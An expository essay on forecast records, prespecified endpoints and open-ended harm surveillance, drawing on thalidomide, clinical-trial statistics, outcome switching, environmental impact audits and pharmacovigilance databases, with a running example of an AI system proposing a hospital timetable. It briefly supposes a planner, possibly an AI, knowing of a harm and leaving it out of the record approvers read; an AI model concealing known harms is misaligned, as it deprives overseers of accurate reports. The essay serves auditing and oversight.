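# Prespecified endpoints and open-ended surveillance for unforeseen harms of approved plans

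## Predicted and unforeseen effects of an approved plan

People who approve a plan usually have a forecast of its effects. For example, a drug company lists the effects and side effects of a new medicine, an engineer lists the effects of a dam, and an AI system lists the effects of a hospital timetable it proposes. Later checks against the forecast can show that a listed effect was larger or smaller than expected, but they don't cover harms that nobody listed. Finding those takes monitoring that is open to unforeseen effects. The best-known example is the harm that thalidomide, a sedative from the German firm Chemie Grünenthal, did to unborn children in the late 1950s and early 1960s.

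### Thalidomide

Grünenthal's researchers published their first paper on thalidomide in 1956. According to Botting's *The History of Thalidomide* (2002), they had measured how much the drug quietened mice and how large an oral dose mice could survive. Doses above 5,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight did not kill the mice, while 300 milligrams per kilogram of phenobarbitone, an older sedative, killed half of a test group. Mice, rats, guinea pigs and rabbits seemed to tolerate thirty days of dosing. A companion paper described 300 patients but had no placebo group.

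Nobody had measured how much thalidomide reached the blood. George Somers, chief pharmacologist at the British licensee Distillers, suspected that his animals were absorbing very little, and later found that a finely ground preparation in sugar solution was highly toxic to mice. Nobody had given the drug to a pregnant animal either. The suppliers later argued that firms did not normally run such tests at the time. Botting counters that the developer of meprobamate, another sedative, had mated treated rats and examined the newborns two years before the thalidomide paper appeared.

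Thalidomide went on sale in Germany in November 1957 and was eventually sold in 46 countries. Doctors prescribed it for morning sickness as well as sleeplessness. Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, estimates that over 10,000 children were born with severe defects. The most striking was phocomelia, in which the long bones of the arms or legs are short or missing. The damage resulted from exposure during a short period, roughly days 20 to 36 after fertilisation.

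Doctors noticed the birth defects caused by thalidomide because such defects were otherwise rare. A Munich gynaecologist who saw one case in 1959 could find no other in the records of a Bavarian institution going back to 1913. A clinic in Krefeld that had seen four limb deformities in the 1950s then saw thirteen in ten months. Tracing the cause took longer. The paediatrician Widukind Lenz asked one family about drugs taken during the pregnancy and received a list of ten that did not include thalidomide. His colleague Weicker found the drug in five of twenty case histories in August 1961 but set it aside because someone had wrongly told him that Americans used it widely and had no such births. He rechecked his files only in November, after two more mothers told Lenz they had taken it, and found 34 cases. In Sydney, the obstetrician William McBride had identified the drug faster. He saw three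 such births in five weeks at a hospital with 4,000 births a year, and the mothers' notes listed only one drug. Grünenthal and Distillers withdrew thalidomide from the German and British markets in November 1961.

Repeating Grünenthal's original tests on ten times as many mice would not have revealed the harm to fetuses, because none of the tests measured an outcome in a fetus. Researchers disagree somewhat about whether better tests would have revealed it. Botting is certain that the tests Britain introduced afterwards, on pregnant rodents and rabbits, would have caught the danger. Vargesson is more cautious about whether anyone could have prevented the disaster, and notes that mice are less sensitive to the drug than rabbits or monkeys. Rabbits seem to settle the narrower question of whether animal tests could have detected the harm, since Somers produced limb defects in them within five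 months of the drug's withdrawal, but someone would first have had to think of testing for effects on the fetus.

Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who reviewed thalidomide for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), noticed that the application described using the drug for insomnia in pregnancy but contained no data on whether that was safe. Reports of nerve damage in adult patients had already made her suspicious. Her objections held up approval until news of birth defects arrived from Europe.

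### Approval and the forecast record

When an authority approves a plan, it allows the plan to go ahead but does not certify that it is harmless. In the European Union, a medicine can be approved only if the data show that its benefits are greater than its risks, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Safety of medicines*. Regulators therefore routinely approve drugs that they know will harm some patients, and they need a fair account of those harms.

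The agency's booklet *From laboratory to patients* (2025) describes the stages that produce this account. Laboratory studies come first, and now include tests for damage to a developing baby. Phase 1 trials then give the drug to healthy volunteers, usually 20 to 100, to find a safe dose. Phase 2 trials test it in a few hundred patients with the disease, and phase 3 trials in hundreds to thousands. If regulators approve the drug, its known side effects and their frequencies are listed in the product information, which includes a leaflet for patients and a longer summary for doctors. A risk management plan sets out what the company must keep studying.

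Trials of this size miss rare harms because they include too few people. If a side effect occurs in one person in 10,000, the chance that a trial of *n* people contains no case is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, or about e^(−n/10,000). That chance drops to 5% only when *n* reaches about 30,000, the figure the European Medicines Agency gives for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A trial of 3,000 people has about a one-in-four chance of seeing one. Even then, a single case among thousands of people, some of them already ill, would be weak evidence that the drug caused it. Trials also tend to exclude patients who have other diseases or take other medicines, because including them makes effects harder to attribute. Once the drug is on sale, those patients take it too, often for longer than any trial lasted.

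Regulators continuously monitor medicines after approval, a practice called pharmacovigilance. They read reports of suspected side effects, new studies and the medical literature. If they find a new harm, they can add it to the product information, restrict who may take the drug, or withdraw the drug.

A plan's forecast record, in medicine or elsewhere, is the written list of effects that its planners predicted when others approved it. A useful entry gives the kind of effect, its likely size, when it should appear and who will bear it. Some entries also become prespecified endpoints, which are outcomes that investigators choose, along with how to measure and test them, before seeing any results. "Waiting times should improve" is a forecast but not an endpoint. "By June, fewer patients will have waited over eighteen weeks than in the previous June, by the hospital's own records" would be an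 endpoint if it also specified a statistical test. Open-ended surveillance is monitoring for effects that nobody named in advance. Its most familiar form is the spontaneous report, which a patient or doctor sends in without being asked about that particular harm.

A plan from an AI system goes through the same steps. Suppose a city asks such a system to shorten its hospital queues. The system proposes a set of actions, such as moving two clinics and changing the order in which patients get appointments, and forecasts their effects. Officials accept, amend or refuse the proposal. The plan is the set of actions they accepted, and the forecast record is the written forecast they had when they accepted them. Unlike in the drug case, the system may have considered many more possible effects while comparing plans than appear in the summary officials read, and officials have no settled way to establish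 what it expected, apart from what it wrote.

### What counts as unforeseen

Drug regulators had to settle a similar problem, because they want quick reports of new reactions and need a rule for what counts as new. eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, the section of the online Code of Federal Regulations that binds American drug makers, defines a reaction as "unexpected" if the drug's current labelling does not list it. The definition expressly covers reactions that could have been predicted from the drug's pharmacology, as long as the labelling does not list them.

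A vague entry in a drug's labelling does not cover a specific harm. If the labelling mentions only hepatitis or raised liver enzymes, hepatic necrosis (the death of liver tissue) is unexpected because it is more severe. Under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), an international standard in effect in the EU since March 2026, even a listed reaction counts as unexpected if the patient dies of it, unless the labelling specifically warns of death. A warning about a whole class of drugs does not automatically make the reaction expected for each drug in the class. When in doubt, a company must treat a reaction as unexpected.

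Medical research offers a closer model for an approved plan, because an ethics board approves a written protocol before the work starts. In 2007 HHS, the US health department, issued guidance on problems that such a protocol did not anticipate. Under the guidance, an event is unexpected if its nature, severity or frequency does not fit what is described in the protocol, the consent form and other relevant documents, such as product labelling. The guidance goes beyond the drug rules by including frequency and by covering a wider range of harm, including economic and social harm and harm to people other than the research subjects.

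An exact definition for plans in general can borrow from all three. A harm is unforeseen if the plan caused it and no entry in the forecast record, as it stood at approval, describes a harm of that nature, severity and frequency, to those people, in that period. If there is doubt, the harm counts as unforeseen. Drug regulators instead use the current labelling, because they want to know which reports contain new information. An auditor judging a forecast needs the version that the approvers read, because otherwise a planner could add the harm to the record afterwards. Forecasts also have to give ranges, or a harm predicted at a frequency of 2% that occurred at 2.1% would count as unforeseen.

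The obvious way to game such a test is to list every possible harm. American drug makers have a small practical reason to do this, because they must report a serious unexpected reaction within 15 days but can leave a serious expected one for a quarterly or annual report. Requiring specific entries limits this tactic, since "liver problems may occur" covers very little. A long list of severe and specific harms should also make approval harder to get.

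### Five ways for a harm to be missing

A harm can be absent from the record, or absent in the form it actually took, for quite different reasons.

1. Nobody conceived of it. In the late nineteenth century the Swiss surgeon Theodor Kocher removed enlarged thyroid glands, and learned years later that one of his patients had become dull and lethargic. Testing Treatments' *Generating and investigating hunches about unanticipated adverse effects of treatments* tells how he traced her condition, and that of others, to the complete removal of the gland. The hormone it produces was not yet understood.
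2. Someone could have raised it, but people judged it negligible. When doctors began to prescribe hormone replacement therapy for the menopause in the 1960s, most of them thought the risk of blood clots in the veins irrelevant, as the James Lind Library's *Reducing biases in judging unanticipated possible treatment effects* recounts. Later studies showed that the therapy raises it.
3. The record has it with the wrong size, timing or victims. Hepatic necrosis under a label that lists only hepatitis is wrong in size. Diethylstilboestrol, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women, caused cancer in some of their daughters, so even a perfect list of its effects on the women themselves would have had the wrong victims and the wrong decade.
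4. It arises only in combination with other plans. Two irrigation schemes may each take an amount of water that the river can spare, and together run it dry. Both forecasts were right about their own scheme. Drugs that patients take together raise the same difficulty, and trials that exclude people on other treatments are badly placed to find it.
5. The planner knew and did not write it down. This is an omitted harm. Grünenthal comes near it with the nerve damage. Its representatives had been hearing since April 1959 of patients with cold hands and feet and abnormal sensations, yet when a neurologist asked the firm that autumn about possible nerve damage, it replied that "no such side effects have come to our notice", as Botting reports. The drug was already on sale by then, so the silence concerned what doctors were told later and not the original forecast.

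The birth defects are hard to place on this list. The meprobamate study shows that a drug developer in the 1950s could think of harm to offspring, which is evidence against the claim that such harm was inconceivable. Perhaps no one at Grünenthal raised the possibility, or perhaps someone did and thought it too unlikely to test. When the firm learned what the drug did to the fetus is still disputed, as Vargesson notes, after more than half a century of inquiry.

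A harm counts as unforeseen if the approved plan does not list it, whatever the planner had in mind. Two people reading the same document can usually agree on whether it lists a given harm, but an auditor cannot tell from the record whether a missing harm was never imagined, dismissed in a meeting or concealed by the planner. If "unforeseen" meant "not in the planner's mind", the auditor would have to establish what the planner was thinking before counting any harm, and with an AI system it is unclear what would establish that. Some harms will count as unforeseen even though many of the planner's staff could have named them, so the term must not imply innocence or blame. Why a harm was left out is a later question that requires its own evidence.

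In 1936, the sociologist Robert Merton published an article on why purposeful action has consequences that the actor did not anticipate. Mica (2015), in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, lists Merton's causes as ignorance, complexity, error, the "imperious immediacy" of interests, basic values, and public predictions.

Ignorance explains what happened to Kocher's patients, and complexity, where too many things interact for anyone to trace them, explains the dry river. Error explains both the risk that people wrongly dismissed and the effect whose size they misjudged. By error Merton meant, among other things, the habit of assuming that what worked before will work again. By the immediacy of interests he meant wanting the intended result so badly that one does not consider the others. A firm that is selling a sedative as completely harmless has little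 desire for tests that might show otherwise, and it may then miss a harm that nobody thought of or one that somebody dismissed. Basic values have a similar effect on a person who feels bound to act whatever the consequences. A public prediction goes wrong when people hear it and change what they do. If the city announces that the relocated clinic will have short queues, patients will come from other districts and lengthen the queues, so the forecast will be wrong about the size of the effect.

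None of these causes explains why a planner would omit a known harm, because Merton was explaining failures to anticipate. Interest comes closest, but in Merton's account it is a reason not to look for harms, whereas here the planner has already found the harm and has a motive to keep quiet about it. More research and better models can reduce ignorance and error, but they can't make a planner disclose a correct forecast.

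## Checking endpoints fixed in advance

A forecast is easiest to judge if someone has decided in advance what would count as it coming true. Drug companies do this in clinical trials, under rules that the FDA explains in *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022). The rules are mainly meant to stop companies from claiming benefits that arose by chance, but an auditor can apply the same method to any written forecast, including one of harm.

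### How a prespecified endpoint works

Suppose a company wants to show that a new drug prevents strokes. Before anyone sees the results, its investigators write down the outcome (a stroke), how they will measure it (a brain scan, read by doctors who do not know which patients took the drug) and when (two years after treatment starts). They also choose the error rate they will accept, usually 5%, and a statistical test to compare the share of patients who had a stroke on the drug with the share on a placebo.

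The test starts from the null hypothesis that the drug makes no difference to the number of strokes. The investigators calculate the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as theirs if that hypothesis were true. If the p-value is no more than 5%, they reject the null hypothesis and conclude that the drug has an effect. If a drug does nothing, they will therefore wrongly conclude that it has an effect in about one trial in 20, half the time in favour of the drug and half the time against it. A larger p-value does not prove that the drug has no effect, because the trial may have been too small to detect one.

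The 5% applies to a single test. Suppose the investigators instead test 20 independent outcomes, none of which the drug affects. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance that all 20 do so is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

The FDA counts only false findings of benefit. With a 2.5% chance of one per test, it calculates about a 22% chance of at least one across ten independent endpoints. The increase may be smaller if the outcomes tend to occur together, as strokes and heart attacks do. Time points, doses and subgroups of patients also add tests, so measuring four outcomes at five time points makes 20. Statisticians call this growth in false alarms multiplicity. They can correct for it by requiring stronger evidence from each test, but they need to know how many tests were run. If a company runs 20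 tests and publishes only the one that worked, readers see what looks like an ordinary result at the 5% significance level.

### Why it helps to commit early

People who have spent years on a plan usually want it to work, and they can read the results too kindly without being dishonest. If a drug meant to prevent strokes does not reduce them overall, they may notice a reduction in minor strokes, in strokes among women, or in strokes in the first six months, and they can probably think of a good medical reason for any of these. They could do the same with a drug that did nothing. If they committed in advance to counting all strokes at two years, the drug has failed its test, and to defend it they have to argue in public against a standard they picked themselves.

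Written endpoints also help outsiders. A regulator who knows much less about a drug than its maker can still compare a result with the endpoint. City officials who approved an AI system's plan for their hospitals can do the same, even if they didn't understand how the system arrived at it.

Investigators can also make a harm an endpoint. They then have to measure it the same way in every group and recruit enough people to detect an increase, so finding no increase is some evidence that there isn't one. The FDA's guidance on multiplicity covers only the safety outcomes that investigators test formally.

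### Outcome switching

Prespecification works only if investigators report the endpoints they chose, and many do not. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, a guideline under which authors should report every prespecified outcome and declare any later change. For each of the 67 trials, the team compared the published paper with a protocol or registry entry from before the trial began.

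The investigators had specified 97 primary outcomes, the main ones a trial's conclusion is based on, and correctly reported 76% of them. They correctly reported only 55% of their 818 secondary outcomes. They also added 365 new outcomes, more than five per trial, without declaring them as new. Fifty-eight trials (87%) had at least one discrepancy, though some of these papers only left out a minor outcome. In 13 trials (19%), the paper omitted a primary outcome.

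Other evidence suggests that some authors switched outcomes to make their treatments look better, which these counts alone cannot show. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review that included eight studies of this question, in which switching favoured statistically significant results in half the trials. A 2024 study described in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2026) found that authors tended to omit outcomes with negative findings from stroke trial reports and add outcomes with positive ones. Authors can also keep the outcome but change when it is assessed. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024) found major discrepancies in 76 of 285 gastroenterology trials, most commonly a different time of assessment.

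The COMPare team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected every one they received. Investigators do sometimes choose poor outcomes at the start, and one respondent in the *COMPare* archive gave this as a reason that prespecification is "not an altar at which to worship". This does not answer the complaint, because the team counted a changed outcome as correctly reported whenever the authors had declared the change. The team also added two outcomes to its own study at the end and declared them.

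Public registries expose changed endpoints only if people read the old versions of entries. Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, traced the full history of registry entries for trials at German university hospitals. In a random sample of 292 trials, investigators had changed a primary outcome in 161 (55%). In 67 (23%) they had made a major change, such as dropping a primary outcome or promoting a secondary one. Only two of the 161 papers mentioned a change. In 41 trials the latest registry entry matched the paper, so a reader would have had to open earlier versions to find the change. In 131 (8%) of all 1,746 trials in the study, investigators edited the registered primary outcome after the results had come out, and in 36 (2%) they made a major change. People who approve other kinds of plan can guard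 against such edits by keeping their own dated copy of the forecast record.

### What a trial with no cases rules out

Even a well-reported trial gives little information about rare harms. Suppose a harm never happens without the drug, strikes a proportion *p* of those who take it, and *n* people take it in the trial. The chance that none of them is harmed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the investigators indeed see no cases, a high value of *p* becomes implausible, because at least one case would probably have occurred. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which seeing no cases would have had only a 5% chance:

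(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If an adverse event has not occurred in n patients, the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit for its rate at about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) credit the formula to Hanley and recommend it for groups of more than 30 patients. At 30, it gives an upper limit of 10%, against an exact value of 9.5%. They wanted surgeons to remember the rule when they read about an operation with no complications or had not yet had a disaster themselves.

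For a trial in which 3,000 people take the drug and none suffers the harm, the upper limit is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. A trial of this size would probably miss a harm that affects 1 person in 10,000. If two million people later took the drug, about 200 would suffer the harm at that rate and 2,000 at the upper limit, and finding no cases in the trial is compatible with either number.

The rule also assumes that investigators would recognise a single case as caused by the drug. That was nearly true of thalidomide, because the limb defects were otherwise so rare, but it is not true when the harm is a common illness. Suppose 1% of people like those in the trial have a heart attack within two years, and the drug raises this to 1.1%. Investigators would expect 33 heart attacks among 3,000 people on the drug and 30 among 3,000 on a placebo. The difference between two such groups typically varies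 by about eight through chance alone, so they could not distinguish an excess of three from luck. Yet this drug would cause one extra heart attack for every 1,000 people who took it, ten times as many as in the previous example.

### Late, excluded and unmeasured harms

A larger trial can reveal rarer harms, but not harms that appear after it has ended. A trial of diethylstilboestrol that stopped at the child's birth could not have shown the cancers that some of the daughters later developed, however many mothers took part.

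The upper limit from the rule of three also applies only to people like those in the trial. If the investigators excluded everyone with kidney disease, *n* is zero for those patients, and the trial sets no limit on their risk. Plans outside medicine can also leave people out. A hospital that judges its new timetable by its recorded waiting times will not count patients who gave up without asking for an appointment.

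Some outcomes also have no defined endpoint. Investigators choose efficacy endpoints according to what a drug is for, and its harms may be unrelated to that purpose. Bindel and Seifert (2026), in *US postmarketed drug removals*, reviewed 166 drugs that left the American market between 1955 and 2026. Some had harms close to their intended use, such as heart drugs that disturbed the heart's rhythm, but others had unrelated harms. Suloctidil, given to prevent blood clots, damaged the liver. Diamthazole, an antifungal, damaged nerves, and danthron, a laxative, carried a risk of cancer.

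Trial investigators also record illnesses that are not endpoints, so a harm without an endpoint may still be in the data. How they collected these records matters, because a checklist and an open question can bring out different complaints. A trial's records on sleep or mood, for example, are of little use if nobody asked about them. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* notes that the latest version of the CONSORT guideline has a new item on how investigators assessed harms.

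### How often safety problems emerge after approval

Regulators' later decisions give a rough idea of how much pre-approval trials miss. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted 3 withdrawals for safety reasons, 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American drug label) and 59 public safety communications. These affected 71 drugs, or 32%. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

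A larger study has since found a lower rate. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, followed 560 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2019. By the end of 2024, the FDA had taken safety-related action on 130 of them, or 23%. The study also examined whether a 2007 law strengthening the FDA's powers to monitor drugs had made a difference. Within five years of approval, the FDA acted on 21% of the drugs it had approved before the law took effect and 14% of those it approved afterwards, a gap that could be due to chance. The change in speed was clearer, with the median delay falling from 3.1 years to 1.8 among drugs with an action in their first five years.

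Rates are much higher for drugs approved on less evidence. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease based on an early marker, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) examined 52 cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later took a safety action on 36 of them (69%), after a median of 2.2 years. This figure is not directly comparable with the others because it includes ordinary new warnings on the label, which 33 drugs received. Only six drugs received a new boxed warning, and two left the market for safety reasons.

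Mooghali and colleagues also noticed that the FDA acted on 12 of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses, but on only 24 of the other 39. They suggest that active monitoring helps uncover harms. It may, but it's also possible that the FDA required safety analyses for the drugs it was already worried about.

None of these studies counted unforeseen harms directly. A new boxed warning may concern a harm that the label had already described accurately, and the studies omit any harm that nobody has yet connected with a drug. The true share of drugs with a serious unforeseen harm could be lower or higher than these rates. Still, the rates are high enough to show that the search for harms should continue after successful trials.

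### Forecasts for dams, roads and housing

Few planners outside medicine write down endpoints in this strict sense, but environmental law has produced thousands of written forecasts. Since 1970, American federal agencies have had to publish an environmental impact statement describing the likely effects of a major project before going ahead with it. Paul Culhane tested a sample of these statements in a study in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987). He chose 29 projects, including dams, highways, power stations and housing estates, and preferred those with about five years of results.

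The statements contained 1,105 forecasts, of which fewer than a quarter included numbers and only one gave a numerical probability. For a housing development in St Paul, Minnesota, federal planners wrote that the schools had "sufficient capacity to handle additional students". The local school had about 300 pupils and had once had almost 600, so the forecast would have held whether enrolment fell or doubled. For another estate, next to a shooting range in Virginia, planners wrote that there was "no possibility that projectiles would overshoot the range". In April 1983 a group of military police hit several houses and gardens with stray bullets, so an auditor could tell that this forecast was wrong.

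Culhane and his team looked for evidence on 239 predicted impacts. They found adequate numerical data for just over half and no adequate information of any kind for 29%. They rated 65 forecasts as close to what happened and only 15 as inconsistent with it. Another 64 were correct mainly because they were vague. Most of the rest fell in between, often because an effect was larger or smaller than predicted. Forecasts about controversial impacts, presumably the ones people most wanted to rely on, were the least accurate.

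Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) had similar trouble in a British audit, *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, which covered 865 predictions from 28 projects. They could check only 488 (56%), mostly because of missing data, vague wording or timing. They judged 79% of those accurate or nearly so. The planners' record therefore looks good among the predictions that could be checked, but the auditors confirmed only 44% of all 865.

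Culhane did not think agencies should write forecasts for the convenience of auditors. He argued that the remark about school places was sensible, and that the law's purpose was to make officials think about consequences and let the public criticise them. Peter Duinker took the opposite side in the same volume, in a paper titled "Better Quantitative and Wrong than Qualitative and Untestable!" Duinker is right for the purposes of an audit, since planners learn nothing from a forecast that no result could contradict. But even a clear failure needs some interpretation. Army engineers deepened a harbour channel near Boston so that larger tankers could use it, but fewer large tankers came because the power station that had received most of them closed at about the same time.

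Both audits also looked for impacts that the planners had not predicted, and found very few. Wood and his colleagues reported six. In 120 interviews with people who knew the projects, Culhane's team learned of three, two of them minor and beneficial. The harmful one came from dredging in Tacoma, Washington, which stirred up sediment that nobody had known was toxic. The team found another five impacts that the planners had badly understated. The Environmental Protection Agency had predicted one of these in its comments, and the Army engineers had flatly denied it.

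The auditors had limited means of finding impacts that the 29 American statements had not mentioned. They relied on interviews and existing records, and the records were often too poor to show what had happened even to the things that planners had named. If nobody had monitored a predicted effect on the fish in a river, probably nobody had monitored an unpredicted effect on the insects. Drug regulators, who collect reports of new harms continuously, find many more surprises per approved plan. Environmental planners may still think of almost everything, as the statements mentioned 188 types of impact, and other agencies and the public could point out gaps before the final version.

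Five years may also be too short. In another paper in the Environment Canada volume, Larry Thompson and Wayne Wetzel examine the surveys that the American government commissioned in 1853 to choose a railway route to the Pacific. The surveyors compared routes by gradient, tunnelling, fuel, snow depth and cost. Workers completed the first line 16 years after the studies. Thompson and Wetzel count among its effects the near-extinction of the bison, the continent's most important wild animal. The survey reports had not predicted or even mentioned this effect. An auditor could have confirmed every figure for gradient and snow depth without detecting the harm to the bison.

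## Reports from people affected, and how a signal is found in them

People can notice an effect that no investigator planned to measure, because it happens to them or to someone in their care. Lenz and McBride came to suspect thalidomide this way. After the thalidomide disaster, governments set up permanent systems to collect doctors' suspicions, and most now accept reports from patients too. These spontaneous reports cost little to collect and can describe any harm, but they are incomplete, and finding a new harm among millions of them requires some statistics.

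### From a complaint to a coded report

Suppose a man starts taking a new blood pressure tablet and loses his sense of taste. He can tell his doctor or pharmacist, who may report it, or he can write to the regulator or the manufacturer himself. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) encourages people to report a suspected side effect even if they are unsure the medicine caused it, and even if the leaflet already lists it (*Reporting suspected side effects*, 2026).

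*"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance* (2022), by Ball and Dal Pan, two FDA officials, describes how American drug companies handle reports of suspected drug reactions. Staff check for the only four things a valid report needs: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a reaction. If they find all four, they must prepare a report. They decide whether the reaction is serious and whether the drug's label already lists it, ask the reporter for missing details, and send the report to the FDA.

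Coders also replace the man's own words with a standard term from MedDRA, an international medical dictionary, so that a computer can count his report together with others. "Food tastes of nothing" becomes "ageusia". Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026), in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, found 24,537 different terms in four major databases, but a new kind of harm may still have no term of its own, and coders will then divide reports of it among several terms. The report therefore also includes a free-text account of what happened, which often contains valuable details that the coded fields lack.

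Finally, experts at the company and the regulator judge whether the drug probably caused the reaction. They consider whether the timing fits and whether something else, such as a virus, could explain the reaction. Ball and Dal Pan note that the assessment still depends mainly on expert judgement, and that nobody has defined the reasoning precisely enough for a computer to follow.

A report of harm from a medicine must name a suspected drug, which is fairly easy because patients usually know what they have taken. Naming a suspected cause would be harder for people harmed by other kinds of plans. If a city's new hospital timetable delays a woman's diagnosis, she may not know that the timetable has changed, so she could not name it in a report.

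### The main databases

In 2025, EMA's EudraVigilance database received 1,765,581 reports about drugs already on sale, according to the agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Many of these were updates to earlier reports, so they concerned only about 1.13 million cases. European patients sent 113,300 of the reports, 11% fewer than the year before.

Software turned the reports into 14,555 statistical summaries covering 2,799 substances, and reviewers at EMA and national agencies read these for anything unusual. EMA examined 1,201 potential signals in detail for the drugs it monitors itself, including some from other sources such as medical journals. The EU's drug safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals, including some about drugs that national agencies monitor. By the end of the year, it had recommended changes to product information in response to 26, decided that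 routine monitoring was enough for 12, and was still assessing 21. The remaining signal, about elderly people who needed hospital treatment after a live chikungunya vaccine, led to a full review.

The World Health Organization (WHO) collects reports from more than 160 countries in VigiBase, the largest such database. Panajotovikj and Mestres compared it with two American databases, FAERS for drugs and VAERS for vaccines, and with Japan's JADER. The last two columns of the table leave out reports about COVID-19 vaccines.

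| Database | Reports at the end of 2025 | After removing duplicates | From consumers | From physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VigiBase (WHO) | 42.4 million | 39.5 million | 41% | 40% |
| FAERS (US, drugs) | 26.3 million | 20.3 million | 53% | 25% |
| VAERS (US, vaccines) | 2.7 million | 2.3 million | not comparable | not comparable |
| JADER (Japan) | 0.9 million | 0.9 million | 7% | 71% |

Duplicate reports can make a signal look stronger than it is. A patient, a doctor and a company may all report the same event, and three reports of a very rare illness look much more alarming than one. The databases also overlap. VigiBase contains more than half of each American database, so an analyst who finds the same pattern in two databases may be looking at the same patients twice.

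In March 2026 the FDA launched a single platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, to replace seven databases that together took in about six million reports a year on products ranging from vaccines to pet food. The new system publishes reports in real time instead of every three months, so outsiders can look for patterns sooner. However, news of a few early reports may also prompt people to submit more.

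EMA began using its first new signal detection tools in December 2025. The EU also ended a pilot in which companies searched EudraVigilance for signals about their own drugs. In almost eight years, companies had submitted 61 separate signal notifications, and only one became a confirmed signal. Regulators were already screening the same reports, which may partly explain the low yield.

### Open questions and checklists

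Trial investigators can also ask people directly about harms. An open question such as "How have you been feeling?" seems the best way to learn of unexpected harms, because a checklist includes only those its writers thought of.

Allen, Mushi and colleagues (2013), in *How experiences become data*, compared the two approaches within two trials of the malaria drug artemether-lumefantrine. The participants were 18 volunteers with HIV at a hospital in South Africa and 80 outpatients in Tanzania, most of whom also had HIV. Staff asked each person a general question about their health, then immediately went through a checklist of symptoms, diseases, body systems and treatments. Researchers later interviewed 27 of the people who had reported more in response to the checklist, for one to two hours each, away from the trial site.

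In South Africa, the general question produced 23 reports of adverse events, the checklist another 20 and the interviews one more. In Tanzania, the numbers were six, one and none. The Tanzanian patients had come to the clinic because they were ill, and the difference between the methods showed up mainly in their medical histories. They reported 285 items in answer to the general question, 245 more on the checklist and another 15 in interviews.

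The checklist did not reveal a new harm of the drug. Trial staff rated all the additional adverse events as mild and unlikely to be related to it. Allen and colleagues point out that such judgements about single patients can be wrong, and that an effect might still appear in data pooled from many trials. The order of the questions also favoured the later methods, since people had already searched their memories once.

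The interviews were most useful for showing why people had left things out. Some had forgotten minor complaints. One woman did not mention that she was blind in one eye until someone asked specifically. A South African participant thought that reporting tiredness after taking the tablet would give the researchers "the wrong impression". Patients on the ward asked one another whether they had the same symptom, and if nobody else did, they might decide the drug had not caused it. In Tanzania, some patients named only their main problem and expected the doctor to ask about the rest, while others hid their use of traditional medicines because they had been told to avoid them. Two people revealed sexual problems or poor memory only in the interviews. The checklist included neither problem, and both people had considered them irrelevant to the trial.

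These answers suggest that open questions are not the best way to find unexpected harms. People asked an open question report only what they think the drug could have caused. They are especially likely to leave out an unforeseen harm, because no doctor or leaflet has connected it with the drug. A checklist of predicted side effects would not help much, but one that covers the whole body can turn up effects that nobody predicted for that drug. It will still have gaps, as the two interviews showed. It makes sense to ask the open question first, so that the list does not suggest answers, then go through a broad checklist, and then interview a smaller group at length. For the hospital timetable, a broad checklist would ask about lost pay, travel, missed treatment and the care of relatives as well as waiting times.

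Researchers disagree about whether to ask patients general or specific questions about harms. Allen, Chandler and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating harm associated with anti-malarial drugs*, surveyed 52 malaria researchers about their latest study. Of the 39 who described an interventional study, 12 had combined general and specific questions, 10 had asked only specific ones and 7 only general ones. About three-quarters of those who gave an opinion thought their own method was the best available. Supporters of general questions want to avoid suggesting symptoms to patients, and argue that patients will mention whatever really bothers them. A doctor from the South African and Tanzanian trials worried that pressing people too hard would produce "a lot of irrelevant grade 1 stuff", meaning trivial complaints. In a randomised trial both groups answer the same questions, so trivial complaints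 should be about equally common in each, but a large number of them can hide a small real difference between the groups.

### Disproportionate reporting

A database of spontaneous reports has no control group. If a regulator receives 12 reports of hearing loss in people taking a drug, it does not know how many people took the drug or how many of them would have lost their hearing anyway. Disproportionality analysis instead uses the reports on all other drugs as the comparison.

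Suppose the database contains these reports:

| | Reports of hearing loss | All reports |
|---|---|---|
| The drug | 12 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 600 | 500,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the share of the drug's reports that mention the event, divided by the same share for all other drugs:

PRR = (12/1,000) ÷ (600/500,000) = 0.012 ÷ 0.0012 = 10.

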